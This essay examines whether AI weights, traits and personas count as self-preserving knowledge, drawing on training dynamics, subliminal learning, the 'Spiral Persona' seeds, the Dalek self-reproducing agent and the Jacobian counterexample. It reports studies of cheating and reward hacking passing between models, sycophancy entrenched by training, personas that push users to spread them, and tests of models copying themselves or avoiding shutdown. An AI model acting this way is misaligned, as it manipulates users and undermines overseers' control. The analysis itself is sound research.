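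A prompt is text that directs a model's output, roughly as a strand of RNA directs a ribosome. A *persona* is a character the model adopts, often because a prompt describes it. The text disappears from the model's working memory after a conversation unless a person or a program saves it. People keep a prompt that reliably produces good summaries, and would discard most randomly altered versions of it. A prompt could also contribute more directly to its own survival, as a chain letter does, by leading the model to write messages that persuade users to save the prompt and pass it on.

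The people who run a model know how to keep the machines working, how to pay for them and why it is worth doing, and they teach this to their successors. Marletto and colleagues observe that the theory of computation leaves out a computer's need for power and maintenance. That need has to be considered when applying the definition of knowledge to a model, because without this upkeep the weights would be lost.

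This practice is the clearest case of the four, since it closely resembles the ideas that kept Theseus's ship in repair. But it might also fully explain why the weights persist, since a data centre can run another model just as well. The weights can count as knowledge in their own right only to the extent that what they do affects whether people keep running them.

### The comparison with wheat

Information can depend on people and still count as knowledge. Ripe ears of wild wheat break apart and scatter their seed, but those of domesticated wheat stay whole until someone threshes them, so the plant spreads poorly without farmers. Early farmers favoured this trait, probably without meaning to, because grain that stayed on the ear was easier to bring home and some of it became the next year's seed. The gene variants responsible helped cause their own copying, even though people did the harvesting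 and sowing.

People likewise keep a model's weights because the model is useful to them. A company would soon abandon a model that produced nonsense, just as farmers would abandon a variety of wheat that produced no grain. In both cases, the information, whether in weights or in genes, has effects that give people a reason to preserve it.

A wheat plant, however, does much more of its own copying. Its cells copy its DNA using enzymes that its genes specify. A model's weights do not specify a disk, a chip or any copying software. In Marletto's terms, the weights are at most a replicator that relies on someone else's vehicle. Vedral remarks in *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors* that computers are clearly not alive and lack purposefulness and intentionality. Neither point prevents the weights from holding knowledge, because a book can hold knowledge without being alive.

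### What training preserves

Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and λ the strength of the decay. If a weight *w* has no effect on the loss, each step changes it as follows:

w → (1 − ηλ) × w

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step removes only three thousandths of 1 per cent. But training a large model takes many steps, and after 100,000 of them the remaining fraction is

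(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. Developers usually reduce the learning rate as training proceeds, which slows the decay. If the rate fell steadily to zero over the same 100,000 steps, about 22 per cent of the weight would be left.

A weight that lowers the loss does not simply fade. The *gradient* measures how the loss changes when a weight changes, and training uses it to move the weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the full rule is

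w → w − η × (gradient + λw)

The weight settles where the two terms cancel. Suppose the loss is ½a(w − 1)², where *a* measures how much the weight matters. The loss alone would pull *w* to 1, and decay would pull it to 0. It comes to rest at

w = a / (a + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a weight with a = 0.9 settles at 0.9, one with a = 0.1 settles at 0.5, and one with a = 0 decays to zero. Most large models are trained with more elaborate rules that rescale the gradient, so the exact values differ, but the same two influences still oppose each other.

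Weight decay thus wears away useless weights as mutation wears away junk DNA, and the gradient protects useful ones as selection protects working genes.

### Memorised answers and general methods

Whole solutions can also survive or disappear during training. In *grokking*, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new questions.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small model that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They had trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but still failed on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes, a general method gradually formed in the weights. This method represents each number as a rotation around a circle and uses trigonometry to combine the rotations. The memorised answers then faded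 from the weights, and by about 14,000 passes the model could do the sums left out of its training.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained the outcome later that year in terms of efficiency. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the general method produces equally good answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. They predicted that a model that had learned the general method would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough set of examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

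Weight decay is not essential to the process, though without it models in these experiments often keep relying on their memorised answers. In 2025 Lucas Prieto and colleagues traced the problem to rounding errors, which grow worse as the model's outputs become larger and eventually stop it from learning. When they changed the calculation to avoid these errors, models learned the general method without weight decay.

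By constructor theory's definition, the general method is knowledge relative to the larger set of examples but not relative to the smaller one, just as a gene preserves itself only within its niche. The memorised answers are harder to classify because they preserve themselves over a thousand passes but not over fourteen thousand. At first they lower the loss, so training keeps them. Once the general method gives the same answers, the model can lose them without raising the loss. Their environment has changed even though the examples have not, because it includes the rest of the model.

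Some details of the general method are also arbitrary. Nanda's model relied on a handful of rotation speeds, but training would also have kept a different set that worked. Models that start from different random weights settle on different speeds.

### Does the information preserve itself, or does the trainer preserve it?

A gene counts as knowledge because its sequence affects whether it continues to be copied, even though enzymes do the copying. Similarly, the mechanism could help preserve itself even though the training software calculates the gradient and changes the weights. This depends on whether the present value of a weight affects its later value.

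The single weight described above has no such effect in the long run. If someone set it to 3 or to −2, training would bring it back to 0.9. The training examples and the loss determine its final value, so the surroundings already contain the information.

The answer can change when several weights have to work together. Imagine a model with three weights in a row, *u*, *v* and *w*. Its output is their product, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(uvw − 1)². Changing one weight does little good if the other two are close to zero, because almost no signal gets through. Suppose all three have the same positive value *s*, with λ = 0.1 as before. Each step then changes every weight by

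η × [s²(1 − s³) − 0.1s]

This is zero when *s* is 0, about 0.10 or about 0.96. If the weights start above 0.10, they move to 0.96 and stay there, giving an output of about 0.90. If they start below 0.10, they decay to zero and training does not rebuild them. The software, the example and the loss are the same in both cases, so a working set of weights helps to cause its own survival.

The signs of the weights also matter. Reversing the sign of one weight in the working set would make the output negative, and training would then shrink all three weights to zero. Reversing two signs would leave the output unchanged, and the new set would last as well as the old one.

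A real model has far more weights and varied examples, so training may produce the same result in another way. Researchers would have to find out by experiment whether a given mechanism resembles the single weight or the set of three.

Genes are usually like the three weights. If every copy of the insulin gene disappeared from a species, nothing in its surroundings would recreate the sequence. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, while the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight at every step. The training data can therefore restore a lost weight in a way that a habitat cannot restore a lost gene.

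Genes also differ from weights because they specify much of the machinery that copies them. This difference does not by itself disqualify weights as knowledge, since virus genes rely on their hosts' machinery and still count as knowledge.

A developer could go further and penalise the model for departing from a stored set of earlier weights. Training would then preserve those weights regardless of what those weights did. As with the imaginary shredding machine, the weights would last because of the stored copy rather than because they were useful.

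### What changes when training ends

Once the developer freezes the weights, weight decay and gradient updates stop. A useless weight of 0.002 and a crucial one of 0.9 then last equally long. If a hardware fault changes either number, error correction restores it whether or not the model needs it.

Biological copying also reproduces junk as readily as knowledge. Selection happens in bacteria when some cells leave more descendants than others, and among frozen models when people decide which ones to keep.

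People generally make that decision about the whole file. Suppose a model is popular because it writes good computer code, and it also has a mechanism for translating Welsh that nobody uses. The Welsh mechanism survives because it is in the same file as the coding ability, just as a useless stretch of DNA can spread because it lies next to a helpful gene. During training, the Welsh mechanism may have preserved itself by lowering the loss on Welsh text. It was knowledge relative to the training run, but it may contribute nothing to its own survival among the model's present users.

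Later changes to a model can again test its parts separately. *Fine-tuning* resumes training on new examples, and mechanisms that those examples do not require may weaken or disappear. *Pruning* removes the weights that seem to matter least. If a developer measures the model's performance only on computer code before pruning it, the pruning may well remove the Welsh mechanism and leave the code-writing ones intact.

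### A replacement test

These cases suggest an experiment to distinguish information that preserves itself from information that is merely in a safe place. A researcher would replace the information with variants, leave the surroundings alone, and see whether the original lasts more often than the variants. The experiment that Marletto and colleagues propose for living and artificial systems disturbs the surroundings instead.

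The procedure would have five steps:

1. Specify the information, its environment and the period of interest.
2. Make variants of the same size and kind, for example by shuffling the weights in one mechanism.
3. Put the original and each variant into otherwise identical surroundings.
4. Record which of them are still there at the end of the period.
5. Where a variant disappears, record whether the original has come back.

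This would be far easier with a model in training than with an animal. A researcher can save the complete state of a training run and restart it as many times as necessary, with the same examples in the same order, changing only the chosen weights.

The fourth step is to calculate the score already suggested for genes, which is the original's chance of surviving minus the average chance for its variants. A frozen file in an archive that keeps everything scores zero. For the three working weights, the variants are the seven other ways of assigning plus and minus signs. The original survives and so do three of the seven variants, so the score is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

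The single weight shows why the fifth step is necessary. It stays at 0.9 if left alone, while every variant drifts away from its starting value, so it gets the highest possible score of 1. But the variants all drift to 0.9, so the original value returns even after it has been replaced. The three weights do not return to their original values in this way. The case that information is preserving itself is strongest when the information lasts if present but does not return if absent.

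If the original does return, the researcher has to find out where it came from. Suppose a company secretly replaced its model with a shuffled version. Users would complain, and engineers would restore the original from a backup. The backup is another copy of the same information, so this is like a cell repairing one strand of DNA using the other as a template. To find out whether the surroundings contain the information in some other form, the researcher would have to replace the backups too. The engineers would still delete the shuffled version, but they could try to recover the original only by training a model again, which would probably give different weights.

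The original may still help to keep itself in existence, even if it would return after being lost. If every copy of the multiplication tables vanished, along with everyone's memory of them, people would work them out again. Until then they would have to do without the tables, whereas people who still had them would go on using and teaching them. The tables would therefore pass the test over a period shorter than the time needed to rediscover them.

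The result also depends on which variants the model is compared with. A commercially successful model would easily outlast copies of itself with shuffled weights. But it might last no longer than a rival of similar quality, if the company and its customers would have kept whichever they already had. Whatever makes both models useful would then count as knowledge under the test, but the differences between them would not.

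Suitable variants of a persona would be other characters with the same abilities, running on the same model. If users save the prompts and conversations of any character they have grown used to, that habit would explain why the persona lasted, and its personality would make no difference. If users preserved one character much more often than the others, its specific traits would be helping it last.

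## Do traits of AI models preserve and spread themselves in practice?

Some traits of AI models survive further training, and some pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. A trait that does either is not necessarily self-preserving, because most other traits might have lasted just as well in its place. Researchers have not designed their experiments to make this comparison, but several experiments show what copies a trait and whether the trait itself contributes to the copying.

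### Traits that outlast further training

A language model's training starts with *pretraining* on a vast amount of text. Later stages use far less data to make the model helpful and safe. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects of these later stages are easy to undo because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

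In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on a dataset in three equal parts, and a version was saved after each part. Earlier versions were then trained on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' answers, sometimes substantially (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligibly (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two losses come from different sets of answers, though, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

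In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most desirable text began with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The decline slowed after the first steep drop. Scores fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the second set of examples pushed the models towards their old behaviour, so they did not return to it unaided.

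Ji and colleagues compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, the stiffness corresponds to the amount of data *D* in a stage of training, and the stretch to the change Δ in how well the model fits that data:

D₁ × Δ₁ ≈ D₂ × Δ₂

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as safety training, a little further training would disturb the safe behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as it disturbed what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues derive this by assuming that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and they name that assumption as the derivation's main limitation.

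In these experiments, the behaviour stays in the weights from one stage to the next unless the training software changes it, and nothing copies it. If elasticity depends only on the amount of data, different behaviour would persist just as strongly in a model pretrained on the same amount of different text. The content of the behaviour would then not affect how long it lasted, so the behaviour would not count as knowledge.

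Later work suggests that the amount of data is not the only influence. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), safe behaviour can leave an imprint in a model that remains after further training has weakened the behaviour. When the model sees safety data again, this imprint helps it regain the behaviour much faster than it first learned it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky". Some of a model's decisions are hard to change even with a legitimate instruction from the business that operates it, and in some conditions fine-tuning makes them harder to change.

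Beneficial behaviour can also become harder to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to give a model beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. It became worse on health questions, as they expected, but its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. The same model without the reinforcement learning was less resistant to the fine-tuning. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They also did not test whether other traits would persist as well after the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the result might be due to the extra training rather than to the traits it taught.

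Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, come closer to the relevant comparison because they gave models with different traits the same further training. *Consistency training* encourages a model to respond similarly to related inputs, mostly without using labels from people. They applied seven versions of it to 108 models that already behaved badly in some way. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

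Whether a trait lasted evidently depended on which trait it was. The model was trained partly on its own outputs, so a trait could influence the data that would later strengthen or weaken that trait. Africa and Mani think the main cause may be a shift in the outputs when the procedure generates its training labels. If so, sycophancy helps to preserve itself in this setting, although the training software still makes every change to the weights. As with a gene, the effect depends on the environment, and a developer who used another kind of training might get the opposite result.

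### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. In a typical experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded the 23 to 38 per cent of answers that were not in the right format and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student came to prefer owls too.

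The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference did not pass, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

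A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its liking for owls equals *a* and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 0.1, so *a* + *b* rises by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.05, and the student acquires half of the teacher's added liking for owls. If the student were a different model whose numbers depended on *b* − *a*, matching the same 0.1 rise would lower *a*, and the student would like owls less.

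Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that a shared base model greatly helps subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
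|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits therefore did pass between different models, but usually weakly, and in Pythia the strongest cases often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general use of language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. When OLMo was the teacher, for example, the Qwen student chose cats in 1.2 per cent of its answers, down from 2.0 per cent before training.

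Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights.

Part of the signal can lie simply in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, but in OLMo models only 5 to 36 per cent did. The rest presumably depends on the order of the numbers or on how they relate to the prompt.

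Subliminal learning can transmit skills and cheating as well as a liking for an animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then fine-tuned a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 per cent. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game produced lists of numbers. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent without this training.

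A trait can also pass to a student model without any text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own writing, which another model, the judge, scored. The judge's hidden preference reached the student through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model.

### Ten generations of owls

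To last, a trait would have to survive many rounds of such copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* with a chain of ten student models. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls and asked it for 30,000 lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. That student then produced the numbers used to train the next one.

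The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its students did so 55.6 per cent of the time, averaged over three separate chains, and by the tenth generation the figure was 21.1 per cent. The untrained base model never did in 300 answers. From the first student to the last, an average step therefore preserved about 90 per cent of the previous rate:

(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

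This copying is poor compared with a bacterium's. As with Marletto's metal rods, which can be any length, the procedure has no way to detect a small loss as an error. The decline slowed over the generations, and Vo and colleagues cannot tell whether the trait would fall to zero or level off above it. They also chose two of the three chains because the teachers in those chains produced an unusually large share of usable answers.

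The trait also remained inside the models when their answers didn't show it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. Adding this difference from a tenth-generation student to the base model made the base model mention owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, even without the instructions.

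In all these experiments, researchers and their software copied the trait by generating the data, filtering it and training the next model. They would have done the same with a teacher that preferred dolphins, so the preference for owls did not cause anyone to train another student. By Deutsch's test of whether copying would continue with something else in its place, this preference is closer to junk DNA than to a working gene.

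The content of a trait can still affect how well the copying works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that the traits most likely to transfer were those that researchers could also induce by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The filter also affects the copying. Vo and colleagues gave two more teachers a larger set of trainable weights, and these teachers mentioned owls in 72 to 83 per cent of their lists of numbers. The filter discarded most of the lists, and the students trained on the rest rarely or never mentioned owls. The smaller amount of data may explain this, but the result suggests how a filter could act as selection. If developers routinely removed every visible sign of a trait, traits that leave few visible signs would be the most likely to reach the next model. A trait could also spread because developers chose its teacher for some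 other skill, much as the unused Welsh mechanism survived alongside the ability to write code.

### Personas that users repost

Prompts are a clearer case of content that causes copying, because people read them before deciding whether to pass them on. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes *Spiral Personas*, a family of chatbot characters that appeared in conversations with ChatGPT and talked at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out how they spread.

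Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A typical user reported having "awakened" an AI and began posting its writings under both their names. Many of these users later shared two kinds of text. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chatbot. A *spore* is a longer record of a particular persona, which lets a user bring it back in a new conversation or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right general kind.

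A user pastes a seed into a chatbot, and the model produces a persona whose messages encourage the user to write and share more seeds. Other users then find these online. People and websites copy the seeds, and the model produces the new text. The content matters, since hardly anyone would repost a random paragraph. A seed is much like a chain letter, except that the model can write new versions adapted to each reader. Lopez also thinks most of these personas reinforce false beliefs in their users. Where that makes users less able to question a persona, the seeds would work like Deutsch's anti-rational memes.

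The evidence is less systematic than the account. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez was looking for this pattern and found the cases among people who posted in public, so they can't show how common it is among users in general. One commenter objected that Lopez had no data for the claim that most cases were harmful. Another asked what the users believed and why they posted, since some may have thought they were helping a fellow being. Few full conversations are available, so it is often unclear how much a user prompted a persona before it "awakened".

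*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) disputes two of the essay's claims but credits Lopez with studying the phenomenon in more depth than anyone else had.

It is also uncertain how much of the similarity among personas comes from copying. Lopez reports that GPT-4o produced them without a seed, and that users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. Anthropic's Claude models had also tended towards mystical talk when left to converse. A commenter pointed out that one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, had probably not been trained on anything written after January 2025, and most of the Spiral posts were written later. The common themes may therefore come from the models' weights and the text they learned from. New personas with the same interests would probably appear even if every seed disappeared.

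The replacement test therefore checks whether lost information comes back. The general theme of spirals seems to come back, so its persistence is weak evidence that it preserves itself. By contrast, if every copy of a spore for a particular persona were lost, the model would be unlikely to produce the same name, history and manner again. Even so, the persona's users might have kept a different persona just as carefully.

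*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's essay, proposes deriving predictions from the comparison with parasites. An experiment could give users seeds that differ in only one respect, such as whether they include a request to share them, and count how often people repost each one. Existing posts alone aren't enough for this comparison, because seeds that didn't spread may be missing from them.

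Lopez suspects that some of the writings are meant to influence later models by entering their training data. That would create a longer feedback loop, in which a persona's text helps produce models that generate the persona more readily. Lopez's cases show people attempting this, but not that it has worked.

### Models that people wanted back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the loss as the death of a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

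Here the users' reaction depended on what the model was like, since OpenAI had given them a newer model and they asked for the old one. In that sense, GPT-4o's weights helped to bring about their own further use, as the genes of domesticated wheat do. Lopez suggests that some personas had encouraged their users to campaign. But users may also have missed GPT-4o because it was familiar, whatever its qualities. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know how many people would have protested over a different model they had used for as long.

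The campaign brought GPT-4o back into use, but the information in the model had not been lost. OpenAI must have kept the weights to bring it back so quickly, so the information would have lasted for the time being even if nobody had complained. Popularity did not keep the model in ChatGPT for long, either. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

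In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, whether or not customers ask for that model. Its reasons included some users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Under this policy, a released model's traits don't affect how long it lasts.

In these cases, people decided what to keep and computers copied the files in the ordinary way. AI companies and outside researchers also test whether models can copy themselves or will act to avoid being shut down or replaced. Some models have done so in artificial settings.

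### Dalek, an agent that contains its own copier

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) that reproduces by von Neumann's scheme. Separate software usually installs, restarts and copies such agents. Xie put these functions inside the agent and wrote all of them into a description that its offspring inherit.

| Part of von Neumann's scheme | What does the job in Dalek |
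|---|---|
| Description | A text that lists every part of the agent, with its program code and its connections |
| Constructor | A program that reads the structure of the description and installs the parts |
| Copier | A program that copies the description without interpreting it |
| Controller | A program that runs these steps in order and starts the offspring |
| Payload, which reproduction does not need | A language model that writes new parts and a compiler that tests them |

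The description also includes the *runtime*, the software that passes messages between the parts. The host computer only runs programs, stores files and carries messages over a network. In Xie's experiments, the host was a Linux machine with the programming language Python.

To reproduce, the agent copies its description into a package, and the controller has the host start the package as a new process. The parent then builds only the part of the offspring that contains its own constructor, copier and controller. The parent sends the offspring the full description with an instruction to start, and the offspring builds the rest of itself.

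Each group of parts has a *ledger*, a permanent record of messages and of parts being installed or removed. The runtime can add to a ledger but never rewrites it. An offspring inherits its parent's description but starts with empty ledgers.

In the first experiment, Xie asked the agent to write "hello" into a file. The agent had no part for handling files, so the language model wrote one. It passed the compiler's tests on the third attempt, and the constructor installed it. An offspring later inherited an exact copy of this part, but not the file its parent had written.

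In another experiment, which took about four minutes, Xie followed a part through three generations. Xie removed the controller and asked the agent to reproduce. The ledger records the request but no offspring. Xie then sent a specification of what a controller must do, without the old code. The language model wrote a new controller, 2,112 characters long, and the constructor installed it. When Xie asked again, the agent produced an offspring whose controller had the same 2,112 characters. The offspring used its own copy to produce a third generation, which also contained the new controller and finished building itself.

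This is the clearest case here of information whose content causes its own copying. The agent could copy the controller's code along with everything else while that code was in place, and copying stopped without it. The exact wording did not matter, because the new controller differed from the original and still worked, but most random changes would presumably have broken it.

Another experiment shows how small a damaging change can be. Xie had the language model write a program that would restart any agent in a group of three that stopped running. The model wrote the restart command as two items where the runtime required one, so the runtime ignored it. The copier had already passed the fault on to the offspring, as a cell's copying enzymes pass on a harmful mutation. After Xie sent a diagnosis and the language model corrected the program, one agent restarted another.

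Dalek still depends on people, since Xie asked for each reproduction, chose the tasks, and supplied the specification and the diagnosis. Each experiment with a real language model was run only once, so the ledgers are evidence that Dalek can reproduce but don't measure how reliably it does. The copies didn't compete, so nothing selected the better ones. Dalek also isn't a full self-reproducer by Marletto's definition, because it needs a computer with an operating system, which is far from a generic resource.

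Dalek's offspring inherit a way to reach a language model, but not the model itself. The agent contacts a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek over the network. Its description contains the code for this, including the address, the prompt and the instructions for handling replies, but none of the model's weights. If DeepSeek shut the service down, existing agents could still reproduce, because the constructor, copier and controller do not use the language model. But they could no longer write new parts unless someone connected them to another model. Xie suggests that a future version could include the training data and the training process in the description, so that each agent could build the weights for itself.

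## Can AI models create knowledge, or only carry it?

In one of Xie's experiments with Dalek, a language model wrote a working controller without seeing the code that the controller replaced. The controller was new, but the model had learned to program from text that people wrote. Deutsch's account of how people create knowledge gives reasons to doubt that such a model can create it too. But his definition of knowledge makes it harder to deny that models can, especially since they began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026.

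### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch, following Popper, holds that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies this even to imitation. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess what each step is for. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating cannot produce such guesses, because it only adjusts or chooses among guesses the learner already has.

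He calls all systems that create explanations in this way *people*, whether biological or artificial. He also argues that one universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so humans could think anything an AI could, given enough time and memory. He thinks people can always understand more, though they will never understand anything completely.

Genes contain knowledge without any understanding. In a 2021 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch said dogs have knowledge in their genes, but that it is fixed and not explanatory. He described a squirrel going through all the motions of burying nuts on a concrete floor, to no effect. He also described wild gorillas that learn from one another a complicated way of opening a kind of nut. Gorillas with a disabled thumb keep making a movement that no longer does anything, which suggests they don't know what it is for.

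Natural selection created the squirrel's knowledge. In *Knowledge Creation*, a commentary on Deutsch's ideas, Hall calls selection "mindless" but insists that it creates knowledge. Hall adds that nobody yet knows how human minds create explanations.

### What Deutsch has said about AI

In *Creative blocks*, his 2012 essay for *Aeon Magazine*, Deutsch argued that the laws of physics allow *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a program that can think as people do. But he thought researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades. He blamed this partly on inductivism, the belief that knowledge comes from extrapolating past experience. He also thought programmers can't specify human creativity in advance, the way they specify a program's other features.

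His 2019 essay develops this using chess programs. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI, he argues, could play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a different game. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, which it could create and revise. He concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to stop training their programs to meet a testable objective.

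SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports a conversation between Deutsch and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about an imagined future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. The result would still look like "a language model output", in the wording quoted by Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. But he stressed that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning them into actions.

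Deutsch emphasizes choice here, as he did in 2019. But his answer to Altman is a concession, because developers train GPT models to meet testable objectives, which he had said they must stop doing. If GPT-8 could qualify, he can't rule out a model just because of its training. He still contrasted people with existing AI, however. According to the summary of another 2025 conversation, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he discussed how genuine understanding differs from pattern matching and why tools enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it.

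### The Jacobian counterexample

Both conversations took place before the mathematical results of 2026. That July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* describes how such a map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space around any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then return every point to where it started. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional version to 1884 and the general one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.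 Several mathematicians, some of them famous, had announced proofs that contained subtle errors.

Alpöge's counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao explains it on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them is (0, 0, −1/4). Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), for which 1 + xy = −1/2 and

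A = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B and C are both zero there. This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

Checking the formula takes minutes, but finding it was much harder. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, and there are at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of the three components. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

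Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune that the proof checker Lean had confirmed the result by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*) independently verified it with another checker.

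The counterexample meets constructor theory's definition of knowledge. People copy and store the formula because it works, and they would have discarded most variants. For example, if the last line began with 3x instead of 2x, the determinant at points where y = 0 would be 3x²z − 3, which is not constant, so the altered map would not be a counterexample. Some variants would have worked just as well. Tao derives one that differs only by a simple change of variables, so the knowledge belongs to a family of equivalent formulas.

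### What created it?

Something created the knowledge of this formula, even if the map itself always existed as a mathematical object and was only discovered. Hall separates discovering what is already there from creating what is not, but also holds that knowledge has to exist in some physical form. As far as anyone knows, no brain, book or computer had contained this formula before.

Computers found counterexamples long before language models. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved a conjecture of Euler's by having a computer search for fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. It found

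27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Few people would credit that computer with creating knowledge, because Lander and Parkin had programmed how it searched. In the Jacobian case, something had to narrow the search drastically, and whether the model deserves credit for creating knowledge depends on whether that guidance came from it or from people.

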